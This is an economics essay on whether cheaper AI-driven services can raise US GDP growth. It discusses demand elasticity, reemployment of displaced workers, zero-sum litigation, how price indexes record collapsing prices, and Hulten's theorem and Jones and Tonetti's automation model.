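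Bessen's very rough estimates show the elasticity of demand falling as products got cheaper, from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in the US cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour. Later productivity gains reduced the need for labour. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for some of that loss.

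The explanation is satiation, the point at which people have nearly as much of something as they want. Bessen points out in a shorter account of the research that the average adult in the early 1800s owned one set of clothes. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set, then a third, and eventually curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so they bought little extra cloth when the price fell further.

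Bessen's model ranks the possible uses of a product by their value to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 possible uses for a legal document, with values spread evenly from zero to $1,000. At a price of p dollars, the elasticity of demand is p / (1,000 − p).

| Price of a document | Documents bought | Total spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
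| $800 | 200 | $160,000 | 4 |
| $500 | 500 | $250,000 | 1 |
| $100 | 900 | $90,000 | 0.11 |
| $0 | 1,000 | $0 | 0 |

Cutting the price from $800 to $500 more than doubles the number of documents and increases spending. Cutting it from $500 to $100 nearly doubles the number again, but spending falls by almost two thirds. Bessen shows that several other common distributions of the values produce the same pattern.

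Cotton took well over a century to go from the first stage to the last. If AI cut the price of a document from $800 to nearly nothing within a few years, the period when demand creates jobs could end before many people benefited. Bessen, writing before ChatGPT, limited the analysis to the next ten or twenty years partly because AI might satisfy all the demand in markets that were still growing.

But demand for some things takes a very long time to satisfy. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses artificial light as an example of satiation. Imas retells the example in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, saying that lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800 and that the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000 by the 1990s. Imas adds that people "of course" did not start using 40,000 times more light.

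In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2015) estimate that the real price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total use rose 40,000-fold. Some of that increase came from population growth and much higher incomes rather than lower prices. They estimate that the price elasticity of demand rose to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s, then fell rapidly in the twentieth century. Bessen finds a similar later fall for cloth, steel and cars, but no earlier rise, because demand for those goods was highly elastic from the start.

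Garicano may still be right that light became a smaller part of the economy. Fouquet and Pearson's two figures imply that real spending on light rose about 13-fold over the two centuries, while British GDP grew several times more than that. But in Sandia National Laboratories' *Cheaper light may encourage more use*, Jeff Tsao says the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of GDP on light for three centuries. People bought far more light in both accounts, though the accounts differ on the share of income they spent on it.

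Energy researchers call part of this response the rebound effect. If a bulb needs half the electricity but its owner leaves it on for 50 percent longer, the cost of running it falls by a quarter instead of half. Likewise, if AI halves the time a contract takes and clients order 50 percent more contracts, lawyers save a quarter of their working time instead of half. If clients order twice as many, no labour is freed to produce anything else.

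Law probably contains markets at both ends of Bessen's curve. A person needs only one valid will at a time, and a large company with its own legal department already has contracts for most of its business. But someone with a $1,500 dispute is priced out if a lawyer charges $2,000, much like a nineteenth-century buyer who could not afford a second shirt. The growing share of federal civil cases where one side has no lawyer suggests that AI is reaching some of these people. It could also mean that people who would once have hired a lawyer no longer do, which would shift demand without adding to it. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals increased as an older kind of legal AI, used to search documents in lawsuits, became more common, although many had feared it would reduce jobs.

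Viewers' time limits how much film and television they watch. If a series cost a tenth as much to make, someone who watches three hours in an evening still couldn't watch 30. Streaming subscribers already pay nothing for an extra hour, so cheaper production can't increase their viewing by lowering that price. Studios can use the savings to make better-looking scenes, as Netflix did with the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, or to make programmes whose audiences would previously have been too small to cover the costs. Viewers value both, but most of the gain is in quality and choice, which are hard to measure. Output would grow much only if the animators and editors whose time AI saves made something else.

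People who have enough of one service still want other things. Imas points to air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, which earlier generations never thought to ask for. But when households spend the money they save on things like these, producers must find workers to supply them, and Case B applies again.

### How quickly do displaced workers find other work?

Case B moves ten people into new jobs instantly and assumes they are as productive there as before. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano describes what could happen if medical and legal services became free. A neurosurgeon might have to become a plumber, and years of training would lose their value. Households would want more plumbing before the new plumbers were ready, so plumbing prices would rise. Garicano still expects welfare to rise sharply, but thinks many displaced workers could be unemployed for a long time. Del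 Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, criticise most economic models for comparing the economy before and after a change while leaving out the months of unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

The best US evidence comes from a survey of people who lost a job because their workplace closed, there was too little work or their position was abolished. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million people lost jobs for these reasons between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had work, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were not looking for a job.

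If 6.6 of the ten drafters found equally productive work and the rest produced nothing, real GDP would grow by about 7 percent instead of 10.6. That is too pessimistic for the long run, because some people in the survey had lost their jobs only weeks earlier and others had retired. Nearly half of displaced workers over 65 had left the labour force, many of them to retire. But many of those who found new jobs earn less than before. Among people who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. More detailed figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that 27 percent of them had taken a pay cut of a fifth or more. If pay roughly reflects what people produce, these pay cuts also mean a smaller gain in Case B.

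Reemployment varied among the industries that AI affects most. In professional and technical services, which include law, engineering, design and advertising, only 59.4 percent of displaced workers had found work and 31.0 percent were unemployed. In the information sector, which includes film and publishing, 76.8 percent had found work. These figures come from small groups, and the survey does not record whether AI contributed to the job losses. Among people from professional and business services who found full-time work, about 57 percent earned at least their old pay, a higher share than average.

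For displaced workers, the state of the labour market matters at least as much as the industry. Only 56 percent had found work by January 2012, when the country was still recovering from the financial crisis, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Two-thirds of workers displaced from 2013 to 2015 were reemployed* (2016). In January 2020 the figure was 70 percent, according to the bureau's *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020). Late 2026 is not a good time to look for a job. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026), the economist Elise Gould warns that companies are hiring slowly even though unemployment is low. People with jobs are staying in them, which leaves fewer openings for everybody else.

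Past automation caused lasting but fairly modest damage to the average displaced worker. A Goldman Sachs study described in Fortune (2026) used surveys of more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. Workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their real earnings fell by over 3 percentage points more. Many ended up in more routine work.

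Those workers could usually find other work, because technology did not shrink most occupations at the same time. Imas illustrates this with an island where people catch fish and pick coconuts. When nets start to work by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves and the island produces more of both. If a machine also picks the coconuts, the workers have no other job to move to. The US is far from that point, but a displaced legal assistant who would once have become an office administrator may find that AI does much of that job too.

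Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, are more hopeful about workers who would have to change jobs. They score occupations on characteristics that help workers make that change. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the middle of the scale, and 6.1 million are poorly placed to change jobs. These characteristics help workers compete for openings, but they don't increase the number of openings.

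So far, much of the adjustment seems to involve people whom employers never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no similar gap. A graduate who never got a first job at a law firm doesn't appear in the survey of displaced workers, so that survey misses some of the labour that AI has made available. Young people have less experience to give up, so they should lose less by changing occupation than Garicano's neurosurgeon would.

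### Work that cancels out

Lawyers may also stay busy without producing anything the rest of the economy can use. Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argues in an essay for Project Syndicate that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what another loses. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage. If every marketing department uses AI to target customers more precisely, the adverts largely offset each other.

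Suppose a bakery and a flour mill are in court over $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages filed. Each files 250 pages at $100 a page, so each spends $25,000 and has a 50% chance of winning. AI then halves the cost of a page. The bakery could file the same 250 pages and save $12,500. But if the mill files 500, the bakery's chance drops to one third, which costs it nearly $17,000 on average, more than it saves. So both sides file 500 pages, still spend $25,000 each, and still have equal chances of winning.

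Economists have a simple model for contests of this kind. Each side picks the number of pages that maximises its expected winnings minus its costs:

V × own pages / (own pages + rival's pages) − c × own pages

V is the amount at stake and c is the cost of a page. When both sides do this, each files V / (4c) pages and spends V / 4, whatever a page costs. If AI cut the cost of a page to $1, each side would file 25,000 pages and still spend $25,000. Real courts limit the length of filings, and a judge can read only so much, so filings would stop growing well before that. The lawyers might then spend the money on something else, such as more expert witnesses.

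The two companies now use twice as much legal work but produce the same bread and flour. Their legal fees are an intermediate cost, so GDP counts only what their customers buy, and real GDP doesn't change. In industry statistics, the law firms' real output doubles, but the extra legal work reduces the bakery and mill's contribution to real GDP by an equal amount. Someone looking only at law firms might conclude that AI had produced a productivity boom.

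The contest also prevents Case B, because the lawyers are as busy as before and none of them leaves to produce something else. Turner points out that employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing despite two decades of predictions that automation would reduce them. An arms race could explain this, but so could a growing economy with more deals and more regulation.

Turner gives no estimate of how much work is zero-sum, and one would be hard to produce because most disputes and adverts are only partly zero-sum. A better-researched filing can help a judge reach the right decision, and an advert can tell people about a cheaper product. Traders who use AI to react to news a second earlier take profits from slower ones, but may also make prices a little more accurate. Some zero-sum work could also add to measured growth, although Turner claims it adds nothing. A divorcing couple's legal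 fees count as household consumption, so doubling their filings could raise real GDP even if the outcome were the same.

There are some signs of the kind of increase that Turner describes. In Ju and Aral's trial, people who made more adverts with AI did not make less effective ones. That would be unlikely to last if every advertiser did the same, because the public has no extra time to look at adverts. The growing number of people who go to federal court without a lawyer could have a similar effect. When one of them uses AI to write a complaint against a company, the company has to pay somebody to answer it, even if it has no merit.

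But for people who previously had no advice, AI does more than keep them level with a rival. Garicano gives the example of a villager in Ghana who has no access to good medical care but can now consult an AI doctor. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a $1,500 deposit might recover it with a free AI-written letter. GDP doesn't change, because the money only moves from one person to another. But the tenant was entitled to it, and landlords who expect such letters have less reason to keep deposits wrongly.

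Even when cheap advice counts as new output, as in Case C, the Fisher index values the extra use at only about half the old price. Once the price has reached zero, further use adds nothing to measured GDP, as Turner says of free goods in general. The effect on GDP would be clearer if free advice gave a small company a sound contract it could not previously afford, and so let it take on a customer it would otherwise have turned away. The goods it sold to that customer would count in full.

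## How GDP statistics record a collapse in price

Critics of the growth argument make two objections. Some say that cheaper services add little to real output, because displaced workers stay idle or the extra work cancels out. Others say that real output rises but the official figures don't show it, so AI could be making the country richer while GDP barely moves. Weak growth figures can't settle which objection is correct, because either could explain them.

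### From receipts to volumes

Unlike cars, legal advice has no standard unit for statisticians to count. According to *Estimating Methods* (2023), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the data behind most parts of GDP are in dollars, not units. The BEA therefore estimates the volume of a service by dividing spending on it by a price index, just as dividing nominal GDP by the deflator gives real GDP.

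US households spent $140.7 billion on legal services in 2024, 8.0 percent more than the year before (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal consumption expenditures*, 2025). The price index for those services rose 4.3 percent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal consumption expenditures*, 2026). These figures imply that the volume of legal services grew by about 3.5 percent. If the index had stayed flat, the same spending would have implied volume growth of 8 percent.

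*AI Dark Output*, a 2026 article by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a basic will whose price falls from $150 to 50 cents in a year. Suppose households get 1,000 wills in the first year and 2,000 in the second.

| Second year | Spending on wills | Price index | Recorded volume | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index reflects the fall | $1,000 | 0.33 | $300,000 | +100% |
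| The index misses the fall | $1,000 | 100 | $1,000 | −99.3% |
| Households write their own with a free chatbot | $0 | 100 | $0 | −100% |

In the first year, the index was 100, and spending and volume were both $150,000. In every row, households have twice as many wills as in the first year, but only the first row records the increase. In the economy of 100 workers, statisticians who missed the documents entirely would record no growth instead of 10.6 percent when the drafters moved to other work.

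A price index can fail to record even a 99.7 percent fall in price if the cheap version comes from a new kind of seller. Lawyers who still write wills charge what they charged before, so comparing their prices from month to month shows no change. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites a similar finding by the economist Jerry Hausman, that the official US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones.

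SemiAnalysis describes the legal price index as effectively an index of employment costs, with no allowance for lawyers becoming more productive. Official documents partly support this. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, law firms usually change their rates once a year, and the producer price index for legal services mostly follows those changes. The monthly figures in the agency's *Producer Price Index* fit that description. The index rose 4.7 percent between December 2025 and January 2026, then only 1.7 percent over the next two months.

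Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends three hours on a contract. A year later the rate is $315, but with AI the contract takes two hours. The client's bill falls from $900 to $630, while an index of hourly rates rises by 5 percent. If the number of contracts stays the same, statisticians who use that index to adjust spending for price changes will record a one-third fall in the volume of legal work.

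But the index responds to more than pay. Its growth slowed from 4.6 percent a year in 2002–08 to 3.0 percent in 2009–18, which BLS attributes partly to discounts, fixed fees and competition from outsourcing firms. This kind of accounting can also record productivity gains, contrary to what SemiAnalysis says, as long as the index falls when the price falls. BEA can also estimate volumes from physical quantities where it has suitable data. But a good count or index for legal work is hard to find, and the Cambridge economist Coyle (2025) is not optimistic about quick improvements, describing many statistical agencies, above all in the US, as being in disarray.

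### When the client does the work

SemiAnalysis gives another example, in which a firm stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI tokens. It concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. This is usually wrong, because the service was an intermediate purchase.

Suppose the firm is a bakery that sells $100,000 of bread to households and has no other suppliers. GDP is $100,000, of which the bakery contributes $90,000 and the human resources company $10,000. After the change, the bakery still sells $100,000 of bread, but it contributes $99,990 and the AI company $10, so GDP is the same. If competition forces the bakery to pass on the saving, nominal GDP falls to $90,010. But the price of bread is easy to observe, so the price index falls too and real GDP does not change. The human resources industry shrinks in the statistics, and the bakery's industry appears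 more productive.

The error therefore matters less for legal work than SemiAnalysis suggests. Businesses provided about 71 percent of the legal industry's revenue in 2012 and individuals 24 percent, according to BLS. When a company drafts its own contracts, statisticians mainly record the output in a different industry, but GDP loses a purchase when a household writes its own will, as it does when a family cooks instead of eating out. If households had replaced half of their 2024 spending on lawyers with their own work, the missing output would have been about a quarter of one percent of GDP.

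Some business output, such as software and films, is at greater risk because it counts as investment and therefore as final output. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that statisticians value such assets either at market prices or at production cost. Suppose a company's programmers build a program for $1 million, and AI later cuts the cost of an equally good one to $200,000. Recorded investment falls by 80 percent unless the price index for software falls by as much. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find that no official price index captures the fall in the cost of AI itself.

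Government services have a similar problem, because statisticians often value them by what they cost to provide. If a permit office used AI to handle the same applications with half the staff, its recorded output could fall.

### "Dark output"

SemiAnalysis uses the term "dark output" for AI work that the national accounts miss or distort. It distinguishes work that people used to do from work that was previously too expensive to do. For example, a company that rarely paid $2,000 for a review of the scientific literature might order one before every project if the price fell to $2. SemiAnalysis expects the second kind of work eventually to be much larger than the first. If a seller has enough market power to keep charging the old price, the output stays in the accounts, and profits replace wages.

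The article also describes how output can be counted in the wrong industry. If a hospital uses AI to process its paperwork faster, the statistics may show only the AI company's revenue, so the technology industry appears to be growing while the hospital's output appears unchanged.

SemiAnalysis' headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or help with, not an estimate of missing GDP. SemiAnalysis ranks the evidence for each task on a six-step scale. The lowest steps are benchmark results, followed by public claims that a product can do the work. The estimate includes a task only if businesses report actually using AI for it or there is stronger evidence. The top two steps are a firm successfully defending AI work in court and an insurer agreeing to cover the risk, and SemiAnalysis has found no examples of either. It says that most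 of its evidence shows AI helping workers, not replacing them.

SemiAnalysis sells a research subscription that tracks these tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its article is a useful list of ways output can go unrecorded, but it doesn't estimate how much is missing.

According to the paper, one possible sign of dark output is that employment has fallen in the most exposed industries relative to the rest of the economy while their average pay has risen. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm has nine juniors earning $80,000 each and one senior earning $200,000, average pay is $92,000. After five juniors leave, it is $104,000. But the same thing would happen if the firm had let those juniors go because it lost business.

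### Can AI output grow by 2,000 percent a year?

In a Bank of Canada staff paper published in June 2026, Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI output directly. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but this study was not part of his work there. They use the electricity that US data centres consume for AI to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. By this estimate, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or by more than 140 percent a year. Physical computing capacity grew faster, by more than 200 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

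They then adjust for the quality of the models. For AI that customers use, they track the lowest price per token at each level of benchmark performance, which fell by about 97 percent a year. Newer models also write longer answers, which reduces the effective fall to 94 percent, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending also grew about 2.4-fold, so output grew about 39-fold. For the computing that goes into developing new models, better methods cut the amount needed for a given result by about two thirds a year, and output grew almost ninefold.

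Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI companies divide their computing evenly between the two uses, because there is little data on the actual split. Their total grew by 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. Both figures are simple averages of the growth rates for the two uses. The Fisher formula that BEA uses for GDP would give about 1,750 percent, still far higher than any growth rate in ordinary economic statistics.

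This doesn't mean that AI became 20 times as valuable to its users. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 a year on AI to check contracts. A year later it can get the same service for about $600 and save $9,400. If it spends $10,000 again, it can check 16 times as many contracts, but it doesn't have that many. It could use a more capable model instead, but a better model adds little for contracts that already pass every check. The economist Timothy Taylor argues on the blog Conversable Economist that quality adjustments describe how the product has changed, and that extra speed and power can be worth less and less to buyers.

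Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP", the value that AI computing adds after subtracting the cost of inputs such as electricity and labour. For 2025 it was about $250 billion at that year's prices but $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the entire US economy produces in a year. Customers would never have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, and most of the extra use happened only because the price collapsed.

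One upper-bound estimate is that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured quality gains in AI had passed into final output. The researchers who calculated it don't believe that this happened. They acknowledge that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value, and say that AI is not yet distorting the headline figures much. Earlier research similarly found that the internet produced unrecorded output, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown.

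They worry that more output could go missing from GDP statistics in the future. Better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how much could go missing. AI that replaces workers would not have that limit.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

Many people pay nothing for AI. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. They warn that measured output could fall while people become better off, for example if sound medical advice from a chatbot replaces an appointment. They think total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts.

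Free services such as search engines add little to GDP. In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, DeLong agrees with the writer Dan Davies that AI search may be very useful without adding much to recorded output. Google can't charge for it without losing users, and Davies doubts that it can raise its advertising rates much further. Advertising is also an intermediate purchase for the companies that buy it, so GDP doesn't count it as final output. DeLong and Davies both suspect that much of the spending on AI protects existing profits instead of creating new revenue.

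Economists measure such benefits as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US adults whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month for a given sum, and estimated from the answers a surplus of $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates $183 billion in July 2026. The increase after March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

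A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. In March 2026 the average value was $124.50 a month, but the median was only $11.40. Slides by Collis on an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 show that about 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, while 12 percent would have refused $400. That estimate uses an average of $98, which comes from connecting the survey's points with straight lines. Half of that average comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the slides show no other prices. Some users were probably also thinking of help with their paid work, and GDP may already include part of that benefit.

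The surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. That is a third of the 0.6 percentage points a year that AI would have to contribute to return growth per person in the 2030s to its historical rate. But this comparison overstates AI's contribution, because GDP also leaves out the surplus from everything else people buy, such as coffee and tap water.

In an essay for Project Syndicate, Turner concludes that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from GDP. Turner imagines that by 2070 a drug could give everyone 100 years of perfect health. Automated factories running on cheap fusion power would make the drug so cheaply that it would count for almost nothing in GDP.

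This describes well what happens to a technology's share of spending. Semiconductors remained a modest part of GDP even as their quality-adjusted output grew enormously. Real GDP behaves differently because BEA links each year's growth to the next. If cheaper medicine raised real GDP by 1 percent in 2050, the level in 2070 would still be 1 percent higher than otherwise, even if the medicine had become free by then. Real GDP would miss Turner's drug only if the drug was nearly free from the start or if the price index missed the fall in its price. Even then, people in perfect health could work for longer, and real GDP would include what they produced.

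### Why unrecorded output doesn't pay the government's bills

If Turner is right and AI's largest benefits never show up in GDP, people will still be better off, but the government can't collect income tax on the value of a free chatbot. It taxes wages, profits and sales, so a better price index would raise recorded real GDP without raising tax revenue.

The same is true of the debt ratio, which divides debt in dollars by nominal GDP. Suppose the economy of 100 workers starts with government debt of $100 and nominal GDP of $100. If legal documents become free and the drafters stay idle, nominal GDP falls to $90 and the debt ratio rises from 100 to 111 percent. At a tax rate of 20 percent, tax revenue falls from $20 to $18. If the drafters find other work at the same pay, nominal GDP, revenue and the debt ratio stay the same, even though real GDP rises by 10.6 percent. Allison Schrager's hope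 that productivity will rescue a heavily indebted country therefore depends on growth that raises people's money incomes.

Better statistics could still help the government indirectly. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent. If free documents pulled measured inflation below that, the Fed could cut interest rates, raising spending, other prices and therefore nominal GDP. If the index missed the fall in document prices, it would overstate inflation, and the Fed might keep rates too high. Social Security payments rise with consumer prices, so overstated inflation also makes them more expensive.

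Korinek and McKelvey are most concerned about taxes on wages, which provide much of government revenue in rich countries. A finance ministry that relies on conventional statistics could underestimate the risk that AI will shrink that revenue within its ten-year forecast period. Taxing AI companies or their computing power might replace some of the lost revenue, but current statistics can't show how much such a tax would raise.

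## How much a few cheaper sectors can add to national output

Legal services make up about 1.3 percent of US GDP, so even a large fall in their cost can add little to national output. The same is true of engineering firms and film studios. This is the main objection to the fourth premise, that the affected sectors are large enough to matter. How serious the objection is depends on how widely costs fall and on what people do once machines take over their tasks.

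### Hulten's theorem

Economists usually begin with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, the percentage gain in national output is the sector's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage gain in its productivity:

ΔY / Y ≈ s × ΔA / A

Y is real GDP, A is the sector's productivity and s is its share of GDP. When several sectors improve, their gains add up.

In the town with one baker and one lawyer, the lawyer earned $60,000 from wills and $5,000 from the bakery's lease. Those sales equal 65 percent of the town's $100,000 GDP, so if the lawyer becomes 1 percent more productive at everything, the town can produce about 0.65 percent more. The lease counts even though it is an intermediate product, because an hour saved on a lease is as useful as an hour saved on a will. The national gain can therefore be calculated without knowing who buys a sector's output.

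The theorem assumes that markets are competitive and that freed labour finds other work. An extra hour of work is then worth about the same everywhere, so it hardly matters where the lawyer works the hours saved. If the lawyer spends them looking for a job, the town gains nothing, as in Case A of the 100-worker economy.

The sector's share here is measured by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other industries. A factory that sells a $30,000 car containing $20,000 of bought-in parts adds $10,000. If robots cut the cost of the factory's own work by 30 percent, they save $3,000, or 10 percent of the car's price. Any saving on the parts is counted under the industries that make them.

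### The size of the sectors

The 2023 shares below come from a detailed BEA table, *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). The last column shows each share multiplied by 30 percent.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Gain in national output from a 30% cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Legal services | 1.3% | 0.4% |
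| Film and other media | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| *The four office sectors* | *6.9%* | *2.1%* |
| Manufacturing | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| *All six sectors* | *20.5%* | *6.2%* |

Software here means software publishers (1.2 percent) and firms that design computer systems for clients (1.8 percent). Media combines film and music, broadcasting, advertising, and book and newspaper publishing.

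The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) warns that figures for such narrow industries are much less reliable than those for broad sectors. It also planned to publish revised figures for 2021 to early 2026 from the end of September, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). But the shares change slowly. The information sector, which includes software publishing, film and broadcasting, grew from 5.3 percent of GDP in 2023 to 5.6 percent at the end of 2025, according to BEA's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). Legal services added $387.7 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025). This was still about 1.3 percent of GDP.

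A 30 percent saving in the four office sectors, spread over ten years, would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, a third of the 0.6 points needed to bring growth per person back to its historical rate. The same saving in all six sectors would add about 0.6 points, which is just enough, and half of that would come from manufacturing. On these figures, the growth argument depends more on robots than on making office work such as contracts and adverts cheaper.

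Industry shares miss a lot of office work, however. A bank's programmers and in-house lawyers count as banking, and a carmaker's design engineers count as manufacturing. The share of GDP that goes to legal or engineering tasks is therefore larger than the share that goes to law and engineering firms, and AI can make this in-house work cheaper too.

However, value added also includes profits and the cost of buildings and equipment, which AI may not reduce. Labour received an average of 57 percent of value added in the US motor vehicle industry between 1987 and 2017, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Even if robots cost nothing, carmakers would have to cut their labour costs by more than half to save 30 percent of value added through labour alone.

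A 30 percent saving is also large for a theorem about small changes. The gain of 0.39 percent from cheaper legal services (0.4 in the table) assumes that clients hardly change how much legal work they buy. If they bought enough extra work to keep their spending on lawyers the same, the gain would be about 0.46 percent. The difference is trivial for a sector this small, but it would matter much more if AI took over a third of the economy.

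### When a task becomes almost free

If the cost of a task falls a lot, its share of spending changes, so the original share no longer measures the value of further savings. The change depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), which measures how far buyers shift towards a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. If σ is 0.5 and drawings become 10 percent cheaper relative to site visits, firms use about 5 percent more drawings per site visit. Because use rises by less than the price falls, spending on drawings shrinks relative to spending on site visits, whereas it would grow if σ were above one.

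Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, build their model of automation around a σ below one. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of all costs become more productive. X is the amount of those tasks that the economy performs, Z is the amount of all other tasks, and Y is total output, each as a multiple of its starting level. Then

Y^(−k) = s × X^(−k) + (1 − s) × Z^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) / σ

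When σ is 0.5, k is 1 and the equation becomes simple:

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/Z

Suppose the improving tasks account for a third of costs and nothing else changes, so Z stays at 1.

| Amount of the improving tasks (X) | Total output (Y) | Their share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 5% |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0% |

Applying the original share to the first doubling would predict a gain of 33 percent instead of 20 percent. The next fivefold increase adds only about as much as the first doubling because the improving tasks now make up such a small share of total costs.

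The same equation shows why every task is essential when σ is below one. As X falls towards zero, s/X grows without limit and output falls to zero, however much of everything else there is. If σ is above one, the economy can produce output without the task, and an unlimited amount of the task would produce unlimited output.

Jones's idea of weak links goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which Conversable Economist (2026) explains with the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One faulty part can make a mission fail even if every other part is excellent. In a May 2026 talk, Jones uses the example of a product like the iPhone, which has to be designed, manufactured, marketed and sold. Perfecting 17 of 20 steps may achieve little if the other three don't improve.

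To find the most that automation can add when other tasks don't change, let X become infinite. The first term in the equation disappears, and with Z at 1 this leaves

Y^(−k) = 1 − s

Solving for Y gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of GDP, using a narrower definition than the one in the table of sectors. Unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

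Their larger example covers all work that a person could do remotely on a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for such cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive multiplies output by 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 1.19. Jones and Tonetti print a gain of 18 percent, but their formula gives 19. Conversable Economist also reports 19 percent, from a journal article by Jones, but describes cognitive labour as half of all economic inputs. If s were one half, the formula would give a gain of 35 percent.

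### How good is the evidence that σ is low?

The gain for cognitive work depends heavily on σ. In Jones and Tonetti's chart, the gain is 14 percent when σ is 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ mainly on research into how easily firms replace labour with capital. Firms can do this by changing the mix of tasks or by giving a machine a task that a person used to do. Since σ covers only the change in the mix, Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates from this research as an upper limit for σ. One review of many studies estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, while two other papers they cite estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If the upper limit is 0.7, cognitive automation could more than double output, so this research alone doesn't establish that the gains are small.

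Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above one, computers should have taken a growing share of national income as they became cheaper. Instead, the share of private business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. People bought much more computing power, but not enough to make up for the fall in its price.

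Software, by contrast, has grown as a share of GDP, with software publishers rising from 0.9 to 1.2 percent between 2016 and 2023 and data processing and hosting from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, according to BEA. σ could still be low, because software companies may not have cut their prices. But Bessen's estimates for cotton, steel and cars also suggest that demand can be very elastic while a product is still expensive. For a task that is a small part of the economy, σ is nearly equal to the price elasticity of demand, so using a single low value for all tasks at all times is a simplification. A low value probably fits better once software is cheap and plentiful than in the first years of falling prices.

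### What if people move to the remaining tasks?

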